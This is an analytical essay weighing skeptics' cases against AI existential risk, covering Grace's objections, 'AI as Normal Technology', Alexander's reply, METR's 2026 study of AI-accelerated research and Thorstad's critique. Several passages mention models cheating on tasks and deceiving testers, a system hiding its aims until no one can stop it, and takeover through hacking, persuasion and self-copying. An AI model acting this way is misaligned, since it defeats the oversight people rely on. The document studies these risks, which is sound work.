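Grace's objection about corporations had the effect she wanted. Jenner and Treutlein replied that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it contains relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. Their reply repairs the argument by adding the premise that AI can grow past such limits. Opponents can now attack that premise, which the original argument left out.

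### How the objections have aged

Three months before the release of ChatGPT, Grace sketched futures without catastrophe. In one, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. By 2026 AI companies were competing to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so it looks much less likely that customers will settle for tools. Her case for weak pseudo-agents looks stronger, because an agent can work on a program for hours without trying to control anything else.

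Grace's guess that AI could learn human values from data looks stronger in one respect, since language models now describe what people want very well. But her accompanying sketch of how this might go, in which developers "basically get what we trained for", looks too optimistic. During 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly caught models cheating on tasks and deceiving people in tests. Many of the tests were artificial, so they are better evidence that training can go wrong than of how bad the results would be.

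She also suggested that distrust might keep AI weak, because people could refuse it money, rights and access. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, and laboratories went on to build more powerful models and connect them to the internet. This is some evidence against her objection, although internet access gives AI much less power than owning property or holding office would. The Alice and Bob argument is also a little weaker now, because developers run agents in teams, so the right comparison may be with a group of people rather than a lone genius. Her question about self-improvement was how fast the feedback loop would run. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which confirms that the loop exists but doesn't settle its speed.

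### Grace's list against the four standards

Grace does fairly well on explicit premises. Each objection has its own heading and attacks a particular step in the argument for AI risk, so a proponent can see exactly what to answer, and Jenner and Treutlein did answer. But she doesn't give a set of premises leading to the conclusion that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, because she wasn't arguing for it.

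Grace repeatedly identifies a quantity that matters, such as the strength of the pressure towards goal-directedness or the share of the world's thinking that AI will do, and calls it an open empirical question. This is useful to anyone who wants to build a model, but she doesn't offer one herself, so there is nothing yet to run or check against data.

Field's survey of AI experts shows that Grace's list represents skeptics' views poorly. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from Vael Gates's 42 interviews with AI experts, and based the survey's nine statements on them. Many respondents thought AGI too distant to worry about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Neither doubt appears in Grace's list, because her argument begins with "if superhuman AI systems are built". She also omits the off switch, though about a third of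 respondents had confidence in it. Her first group of objections does match the views of respondents who expect AI to remain a tool.

Grace comes closest to meeting the standard of advance predictions. After almost every objection, she describes what the world might look like if the objection is right, and some of these descriptions could turn out to be false, such as the one in which training has never unexpectedly produced an agent. But she gives no dates or probabilities and doesn't predict that any of them will happen. Several describe a world that already has superhuman AI, and others describe a world much like the present one, which proponents of the AI risk case would also expect for now.

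### Three later collections

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy, is far broader than Grace's list. It quotes dozens of critics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and includes the doubts about timing that Grace leaves out. However, it sorts the critics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Magnus Vinding, for example, argues that a single machine is very unlikely to overpower all of human civilisation and its machines. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a new system would be free of human limits such as fatigue, which doesn't address the comparison with civilisation as a whole.

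Some of its replies also shift the burden of proof. It suggests asking doubters to prove that superintelligence is impossible, as Häggström's imaginary O.V. does. It answers the claim that there is no evidence a superintelligence would want to harm people by saying that there is no evidence for either side, and then recommends preparing for the worst because the stakes are high. That may be good advice, but the reply concedes the skeptic's point about the evidence.

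*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) instead lists arguments for the risk, with a few counterarguments under each. Only one of the ten is about competent agents with bad goals. Others are that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and that events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. Objections to the 2022 argument don't address most of the ten.

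When AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on LessWrong, a commenter called its counterarguments "consistently bad", as though the compilers hadn't been talking to good critics, and suggested others. One was that AI systems already understand people well, because they learn about human motives from human writing and then work as assistants. Another was that AI could make treaties easier to enforce, for instance if a neutral AI inspector inside weapons laboratories reported violations and leaked nothing else. The commenter found some of these stronger than the arguments for the risk, but had trouble judging because they had lived among people devoted to promoting those arguments.

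Another reader thought a few corporations might be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check, so saw no need to explain why corporations are not one. The reader cited leaded petrol and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed 3,787 people. Someone else asked whether the same checks would be unavailable for AI, which is a better form of Grace's question. The only reply was that an AI might be unusually good at finding loopholes.

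Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and gave each one numbered premises. According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing, by feeding hype, giving technology executives too much influence over policy, and turning public debate and legislation towards future systems. Thorstad made a version of it in a 2024 blog post. Swoboda and colleagues find these claims "largely unsupported". ChatGPT more simply explains the rise in investment, and California's governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Even if the argument were sound, it would only be about what people should discuss, and would give no one a reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

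According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and lack of foresight. Society has reason to reduce those failings anyway, so on this view it need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which researchers each act responsibly, but their separate discoveries add up to something dangerous. A defender can call the researchers' lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from technology counts as a result of human frailty and the premise becomes uninformative. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many serious risks, but argue that people may still need research on takeover to know which failings matter.

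According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, refuse it weapons, keep control of the energy and computer chips it needs, or switch it off. The paper dismisses the chances that come after a superintelligence exists, because such a system could hack computers, persuade people and copy itself. It describes deciding not to build one as more promising, but questions whether people will recognise the danger in time and cooperate.

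It dismisses the later checkpoints too quickly. Critics had argued that an AI would need people to keep its power and chip supply going until the economy was fully automated. An AI could gain money and access through hacking and clever trading, but people would still have to do the physical work, so the objection holds until full automation. However, the argument shows only that humans can prevent disaster, and a counter-case would have to show that they probably will.

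### Who writes the lists, and whether the objections add up

Most compilers of these lists take the risk seriously. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, and his earlier *AI Risk Skepticism* ends with suggestions for reducing skepticism among AI researchers. PauseAI condensed the 2023 survey into a page of claims and answers, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent proponent of the case for AI risk, answers the "no worry" arguments he has heard in conversation in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also addresses objections such as "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body".

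None of this weakens the objections in the lists, and a worried author can describe a skeptic's view accurately. But someone who collects objections in order to answer them has little reason to look for the hardest ones or develop them further, as the LessWrong commenter complained. Swoboda and colleagues say that they weren't aiming for exact interpretation and don't attribute a whole argument to any particular critic. That is fair in a philosophical exercise, but it means that no skeptic has to feel refuted when a reconstruction fails. A list could represent skeptics if a good number of them read it and agreed that it gave their reasons. The interviews behind Field's survey are a better start than any of the compilations, because Gates presented the case for risk to experts and recorded their replies.

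A long list can also look stronger than it is. Suppose someone finds ten objections to the argument for catastrophe and gives each a 20% chance of defeating it. If the objections are independent, the argument has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of surviving them all. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, that chance is 80%. Many of Grace's objections about power share the assumption that AI will improve gradually enough for people and institutions to respond. Grace and Young acknowledge the same problem with their ten arguments for AI risk, which often don't describe independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. And 11% would be the chance that this one argument works, not the chance of a catastrophe.

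Some objections also describe incompatible worlds. In one of Grace's sketches, AI systems have learned human values so well that it is hard to tell them from people. In another, humanity is safe because everyone knows that AIs are "psychopaths bent on taking power". A critic can legitimately use the second as a fallback, arguing that AI will probably have good values and that if it doesn't, people will distrust it. But the critic then has to estimate how much distrust would help if training had already failed to give AI good values.

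The arguments that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct fit together even less well. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the danger comes from people who are careless, short-sighted or malicious. The Checkpoints Argument depends on people noticing the danger and acting sensibly before it is too late, so a skeptic who believes the first argument should be less reassured by the second.

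## "AI as Normal Technology" as a statement of the counter-case

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, commits them to a view of what will happen, which a list of objections would not. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027*, and many readers have treated the two as opposite ends of the debate.

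Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They mean it as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat the technology. They argue that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject both hopeful and fearful views of AI as something like a separate species.

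"AI as Normal Technology" is meant to describe the median outcome and gives no probabilities. That isn't enough to answer someone who puts the risk of the worst outcomes at 10%, so the paper also needs reasons to think those outcomes are very unlikely.

### Why they expect change to take decades

The first part of the essay is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor identify four stages in AI's path into the world, adapting a standard theory of how innovations spread. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists what slows each stage.

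| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
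| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Many people have to change what they do together |

*Lab vs. Life*, a blog post whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, quotes several of their examples. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models retrieve easily, and gives little indication of whether a model could practise law. A sepsis prediction tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

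The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only three hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars, by contrast, have to learn on real roads, and after about twenty years of development Waymo's cars still weren't carrying passengers on freeways or in snow when the post appeared. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate two such delays: developers have to wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

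The argument from slow adoption is strongest where patients, passengers or regulators limit how quickly AI can be introduced. It is much weaker inside an AI company, whose engineers can start using a new model as soon as it is trained. People who warn about AI risk expect the danger to begin there. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, and slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent that.

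### Superintelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and separate it into capability, which is roughly what a system can do on a task, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. People today have almost the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more control over their surroundings, because of better tools and more knowledge. Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob makes a similar point.

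Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among people's tools, so they compare AI with people who are using AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than those people. In his slides, Narayanan divides the limits on human performance into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). Faster computation gives a machine a decisive lead in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are not like chess. Speed helps much less when the task itself leaves little room for improvement, or when progress has to wait for a clinical trial.

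*AI as Normal Technology* compares AI alone with people using AI, which makes superhuman AI hard to recognise even if it exists. A chess player who accepts every move an engine suggests plays exactly as well as the engine, so "a person with AI" can never do worse than AI alone. The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. Someone trying to stop a hostile system would have to rely on other systems, which might be weaker or have the same faults. *Lab vs. Life* also objects that AI no cleverer than people could still have a large effect if it worked much faster and in millions of copies.

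### Why they expect people to stay in control

Separating capability from power matters for safety because it means a more capable system doesn't automatically become more powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* highlights a diagram in the essay that shows this as the central disagreement. On the superintelligence view, capability leads to power and then to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene between capability and power by deciding how they use an AI system and what it is allowed to do.

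The control methods Narayanan and Kapoor list include testing systems before release, monitoring them afterwards, and fitting failsafes that stop a system when it leaves set limits. Developers can also give a system only the abilities its job needs, or use simpler, more trusted AI to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They expect market forces to bring most of this about, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Control of this kind does not depend on alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

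Written out as premises, their case against losing control looks roughly like this:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it.
2. Deployment goes through slow stages, which give people many chances to intervene.
3. A more capable system does not gain power automatically.
4. Available methods can control AI even if its goals are wrong.
5. Companies will use these methods because uncontrolled AI is bad for business, and regulation can add to the pressure.

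If all five claims are true, people will probably stay in control. A proponent of the risk case can deny the first by pointing out that a company might use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. The fourth is open to the objection that a system might behave well until nobody can stop it. The fifth is doubtful for the same reason. Businesses notice errors that cost them money, and a system that concealed its aims might make very few of those.

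Critics have also questioned what human control would amount to. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as describing, in an interview, chief executives who hand most of the big decisions to AI. An executive who approves everything an AI recommends is only nominally in charge. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can do, "including manage other AIs". If so, it could take over the supervisory jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have. theahura thinks the burden of proof now falls on those who deny this. But not having heard a reason why AI will fall short of people's abilities is weak evidence that it won't, as Häggström's imaginary O.V. was meant to show.

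Narayanan and Kapoor admit that letting AI complete larger tasks on its own will be "an ever-present temptation", but they think the risks will discourage people from giving up too much control. *Lab vs. Life* reduces the essay to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people supervising it. Because the counter-case depends on that choice, it needs evidence that competing companies will supervise AI, as well as good reasons for them to do so.

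### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against some precautions, so they do owe an argument about policy, and they provide one. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can build or obtain dangerous AI. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan's slides list a free press and fair labour markets among these defences.

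"AI as Normal Technology" objects to nonproliferation mainly because it relies on a single chokepoint. If that chokepoint fails, society faces the danger suddenly, with no practice in handling it. Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and in government, which Narayanan thinks makes society less resilient. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, measures designed for superintelligence would therefore make things worse.

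The journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the wisest pieces he had read about AI, then asked what follows if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They warn that policymakers who keep neglecting it may be forced into extraordinary measures, which would be more burdensome and less effective.

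The argument for resilience is reasonable for cyberattacks or disinformation, where society can recover and strengthen its defences. It is much less convincing for extinction, after which nobody can recover. Resilience helps there only if the defences stop a disaster before it becomes total, which again depends on the claim that people will have time to react. If they won't, a single chokepoint that might fail could still be better than none.

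### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Forecasting and persuasion are both good subjects for a bet between the two sides. An AI trying to take power would benefit from being able to predict how governments would react and persuade people to help it. If AI stayed no better than trained people at either task, scenarios in which it takes over by outwitting people would become less plausible. Scenarios that depend on hacking or on the speed of AI research would remain.

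The reasoning behind the first prediction is that trained humans are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes this precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability q, given all the information anyone could use, a forecaster who says p should expect a score of

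q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Skill cannot reduce the first term. The second is the forecaster's own error, which Narayanan and Kapoor are betting is nearly zero for a trained team.

Suppose q is 70%. A perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. On any single question, luck affects the scores far more than this difference in skill does. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 340 independent questions like this one. A forecaster's record on a handful of elections therefore can't confirm or refute the prediction.

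Narayanan and Kapoor also did not say how large a lead would be "meaningful", or by what date the prediction should be judged. Anyone scoring it in late 2026 has to choose a margin, a set of questions and a team of humans, and decide which tools are simple enough for the team to use. A team that could copy the best AI forecaster would never lose to it by much. The irreducible error can also change, because better polling allows better forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide.

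Persuasion is harder to score because changing people's opinions or selling them things refutes the prediction only if they acted against their own interest, and somebody has to determine what that interest was. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves, so experiments have to use small stakes. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the harm done by flattering chatbots, including cases that people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. That harm is some reason to doubt the prediction, but refuting it would require comparing the chatbots with what a trained human manipulator could do.

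Both predictions are worded so loosely that in late 2026 anyone could find a reading to support the claim that either had held or failed. Adding a date, a margin and a named human team would fix this with little effort.

### A weak claim that could be wrong wholesale

In the guide, which was meant to clear up misunderstandings, Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their thesis is the causal chain from AI's capabilities to its effects on society, rather than any particular effect. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. They state it only because the rival worldview, in which superintelligence is coming, contradicts it.

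The weak claim does not support much of a forecast. Proponents of AI risk can accept that AI affects the world through deployment and that people could intervene at several points. Many of them expect this process to be short, or expect people to miss their chances to intervene. To conclude that the risk of catastrophe is low, Narayanan and Kapoor need stronger claims, such as that transformation will take decades and that control is not hard. Those claims are far from tautological, and the plausibility of the weak claim does not make them plausible.

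In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will more likely be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong", because each worldview is a tight bundle of assumptions and mixing worldviews risks contradiction. (They did agree with the *AI 2027* team on enough to publish a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025).) Their admission is creditable, because it means that the failure of one part should reduce confidence in the others. Later in the guide, however, they say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. If so, finding that AI spreads quickly through the economy would leave their confidence that AI can be controlled mostly intact. They should say which parts depend on each other, because critics need to know which claims a failed prediction would count against.

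Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the label of skeptic. They say in their guide that their view could seem skeptical only in Silicon Valley, since they expect AI to have profound effects. They aren't skeptical about AI's importance, but they reject the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's control of its future, which makes them skeptics about AI risk in the sense used here. They owe grounds for their forecast whatever they call themselves.

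### Declining to describe 2035

When the *AI 2027* forecasters ask Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to answer the same question about 2035 or 2045. They write that producing this kind of scenario "is only a meaningful activity within [the forecasters'] worldview". They think people's choices could lead to radically different futures, and that nobody can foresee the social effects of even present AI three to five years ahead.

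In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast, "What 2026 looks like". By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded. A detailed story of 2045 would probably do worse, and people can test a theory without one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument already implies a forecast for 2035. If transformative effects take decades, most will not have happened by then, and people will still be supervising AI at work. They could turn that into a few measurable claims, such as a ceiling on economic growth or on the share of companies that run without human managers, and leave the rest open. They are entitled to refuse to write a story about the future, but their reasons for refusing don't excuse them from giving figures.

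Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that new models should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and brought the essay new readers, they told those readers that they might have misunderstood it. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointment should count as evidence about the thesis. This is consistent, but it means the thesis has to be tested against diffusion. They offer figures on diffusion, for example that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after release. But these figures describe present use, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what level of use would show that they had been wrong.

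### Alexander's response

Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* side in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six claims that he finds in the essay:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
- Strict speed limits apply to AI progress.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- Control without alignment is enough to deal with the risk.
- Some risks are "speculative" and deserve lower priority.
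- Nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

Alexander calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". His side expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and then to become so capable that any argument about what it can't do is irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in the guide that he mostly talks past them, and gave two main examples. One is recursive self-improvement, which matters a great deal to him but which they had barely mentioned. They said they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. The other is human ability. Alexander argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so nobody should expect humans to be near the best possible score. They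 replied that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology, and that their essay had a section on this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the savanna is fair, since their prediction concerned trained teams with computers. But the correction doesn't answer Alexander's question. An AI can use the same polls and training, and nobody has shown that a trained team with simple tools forecasts almost as well as those resources allow. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting, unlike chess, has a fairly simple computational structure. Their prediction is a test of that hypothesis, so they can't use the hypothesis as evidence that the prediction will hold.

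The defence fails on self-improvement. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. By their own account, it is a crux for them too, meaning a question whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute. Most of the other claims Alexander attacks don't depend on either misunderstanding. The question of whether control works without alignment, for example, means much the same to both sides, and it deserved a direct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor offered moderated conversations instead and had held eight to ten of them in the previous year, so they were not avoiding their critics.

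Alexander's argument is similarly hard to refute. If self-improvement makes every claim about AI's limits irrelevant, no evidence about those limits can count against him, just as no amount of good behaviour could reassure Bostrom. His view can be refuted mainly if its timeline of two to ten years proves wrong.

### Watters on the word "normal"

Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to the AI industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk on AI in education, the education technology writer Watters (2026) asks what changed between *AI Snake Oil*, their earlier book about AI that does not work as advertised, and the essay. Watters doesn't think AI has started working as advertised since the book. Watters thinks that people who call AI normal are telling a story in which technology always moves towards "progress" and people can only adapt. Watters also quotes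 the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers serve the companies and government agencies that fund them. So Watters wants people to ask who has power over AI and to remember that they can refuse it.

Watters admits that this may be an ungenerous reading, and in places it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that normal does not mean mundane, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own course. One of Narayanan's slides advises worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Watters also agrees with them that people who predict doom exaggerate AI's abilities and ignore society's power to respond.

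But the criticism exposes an ambiguity in the claim that people will stay in control. If a few companies controlled AI and everybody else had no say, the prediction would be correct even though most people had lost control of their future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality to be among the harms of normal AI. Their answer to the fear that machines will take over does little to reassure someone who fears the companies that own them.

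### The exception for self-improvement

By July 2026, the concession had moved from a footnote to the opening of the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, if it made AI's future effects look very different from past ones. Ten months earlier, the guide had said that the thesis held even with self-improvement.

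He kept part of the stronger position. He argued that people should take self-improvement seriously but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he was not very worried about it. The prediction about jobs could turn out to be false, so it is more useful as a test than the general defence of the framework.

The exception is too loose to make the framework testable. A theory that holds unless some event occurs is testable if people can recognise the event independently of whether the theory has failed. "Metal bridges stand unless the load exceeds forty tonnes" is testable because anyone can weigh the load. Narayanan describes the discontinuity partly by its result, that effects stop looking like past ones. If AI transformed the economy in three years, the framework's defenders could therefore say that the exception had applied rather than admit that the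 framework had failed.

Evidence about how close the exception might be came four months after the keynote. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On those estimates, AI adds roughly 0.8 years of progress, at the old rate, to each year. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would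 stop the acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for such work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

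A doubling is not obviously a discontinuity. It might be a single jump in productivity, after which progress continues at the new pace, or the start of a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. One year of data can't show which is happening. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

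METR's finding also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because it concerns what models can do on well-defined tasks and the thesis concerns what happens when society uses them. But it counts against a supporting claim in the guide, that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. A defender could reply that AI has not reached that point, since people still run the research at Anthropic. Even so, "nowhere close" is no longer a fair description when AI supplies most of a doubling in the pace of that research.

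Anthropic's safety policy shows how to make the exception precise. As Cotra explains, the company defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when overall progress is, or seems about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and automating research is a plausible cause. The company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. People can argue about such a threshold because it contains a number. Narayanan could adopt it, or name a higher one, and say what he would conclude if AI passed it.

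Until he does, the exception shelters the thesis more than it exposes it. It also weakens the thesis as a counter-case, because it sets aside the possibility that worries many proponents most. Let D be a discontinuity caused by self-improvement. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(catastrophe | D) + P(not D) × P(catastrophe | not D)

The framework, as Narayanan defended it in Seoul, covers only the second product. Even if he is completely right and that product is zero, someone who gives D a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 30% chance if D happens, still arrives at a total risk of 6%. The guide's argument about external obstacles and the case for control without alignment do bear on the first product. But Narayanan and Kapoor have not put a figure on either of its factors, and a reader needs one to tell whether the risk is 6% or 0.1%.

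### How far the framework meets the four standards

The framework is more explicit about its premises than Grace's list, because it gives reasons to expect that people will stay in control. But Narayanan and Kapoor present the essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and leave readers to extract the propositions, of which Alexander found six. Readers can dispute particular steps, but they cannot always be sure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider those steps essential. The guide makes this harder by moving between a weak claim and much stronger ones.

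The framework partly meets the standard of a testable model. It names causes, puts them in order, and gives each stage its own kind of evidence: benchmarks for invention, studies of how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion. Few other texts on either side specify so clearly what to measure. But the model has no equations, rates or probabilities, so nobody can run it and compare the output with data, which is the test Cowen wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could have large effects. They say their theses will be under much more strain if agents cross the system's thresholds. The plan is a promising start if they publish those thresholds in advance.

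"AI as Normal Technology" deserves partial credit for advance predictions. Its claims about forecasting and persuasion were on record in April 2025. Those claims, and its claim that transformation will take decades, differ from what many proponents expect. But all three lack the dates and margins needed to show them wrong, and the only date Narayanan and Kapoor give the *AI 2027* forecasters is qualified with "pretty much". They plan to finish a book on the framework in late 2026 and publish it in 2027, and could add dates and margins there.

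"AI as Normal Technology" has no obvious rival as a representative statement of the skeptics' case. Executives told Narayanan and Kapoor that the essay matched how they already thought about AI, newspapers and magazines have discussed it at length, and Narayanan was still making the case in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, reports that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable". *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may be right but doesn't affect whether the essay is true. A proponent of the case for AI risk who refuted the essay would have answered reasons that many people hold. But Watters would not feel refuted, and neither would skeptics who expect AI to automate most work quickly and still think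 it will turn out well.

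## Other cases skeptics have published, and whether they form one case

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on slow diffusion and human control. Other skeptics reject the warning for different reasons, and some expect AI to improve or spread much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Doubts about speed

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the claim that AI systems that improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only how fast it would grow from there. One of the two arguments he examines comes from Bostrom, who used a simple formula:

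Rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into design, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further gain requires. If optimization power rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the rate of growth proportional to I² and takes intelligence to infinity in 18 months. He based this on Moore's law, treating the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort rose sharply. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because companies spent vastly more on it.

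He gives three other reasons for doubt. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. And fast growth often stops. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at about 11 billion.

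Thorstad became more cautious between the working paper and the published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In the working paper (Thorstad 2022), he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence". In the published version, he calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low credence", which is closer to an undercutting objection. He also acknowledges that some arguments for existential risk, including Carlsmith's, don't need an intelligence explosion. He thinks their defenders still have to explain how AI would take control if people had time to react, how powers such as hacking and money could end humanity, and why anyone should act now. These are requests for more argument and give no reason to think that Carlsmith's conclusion is false.

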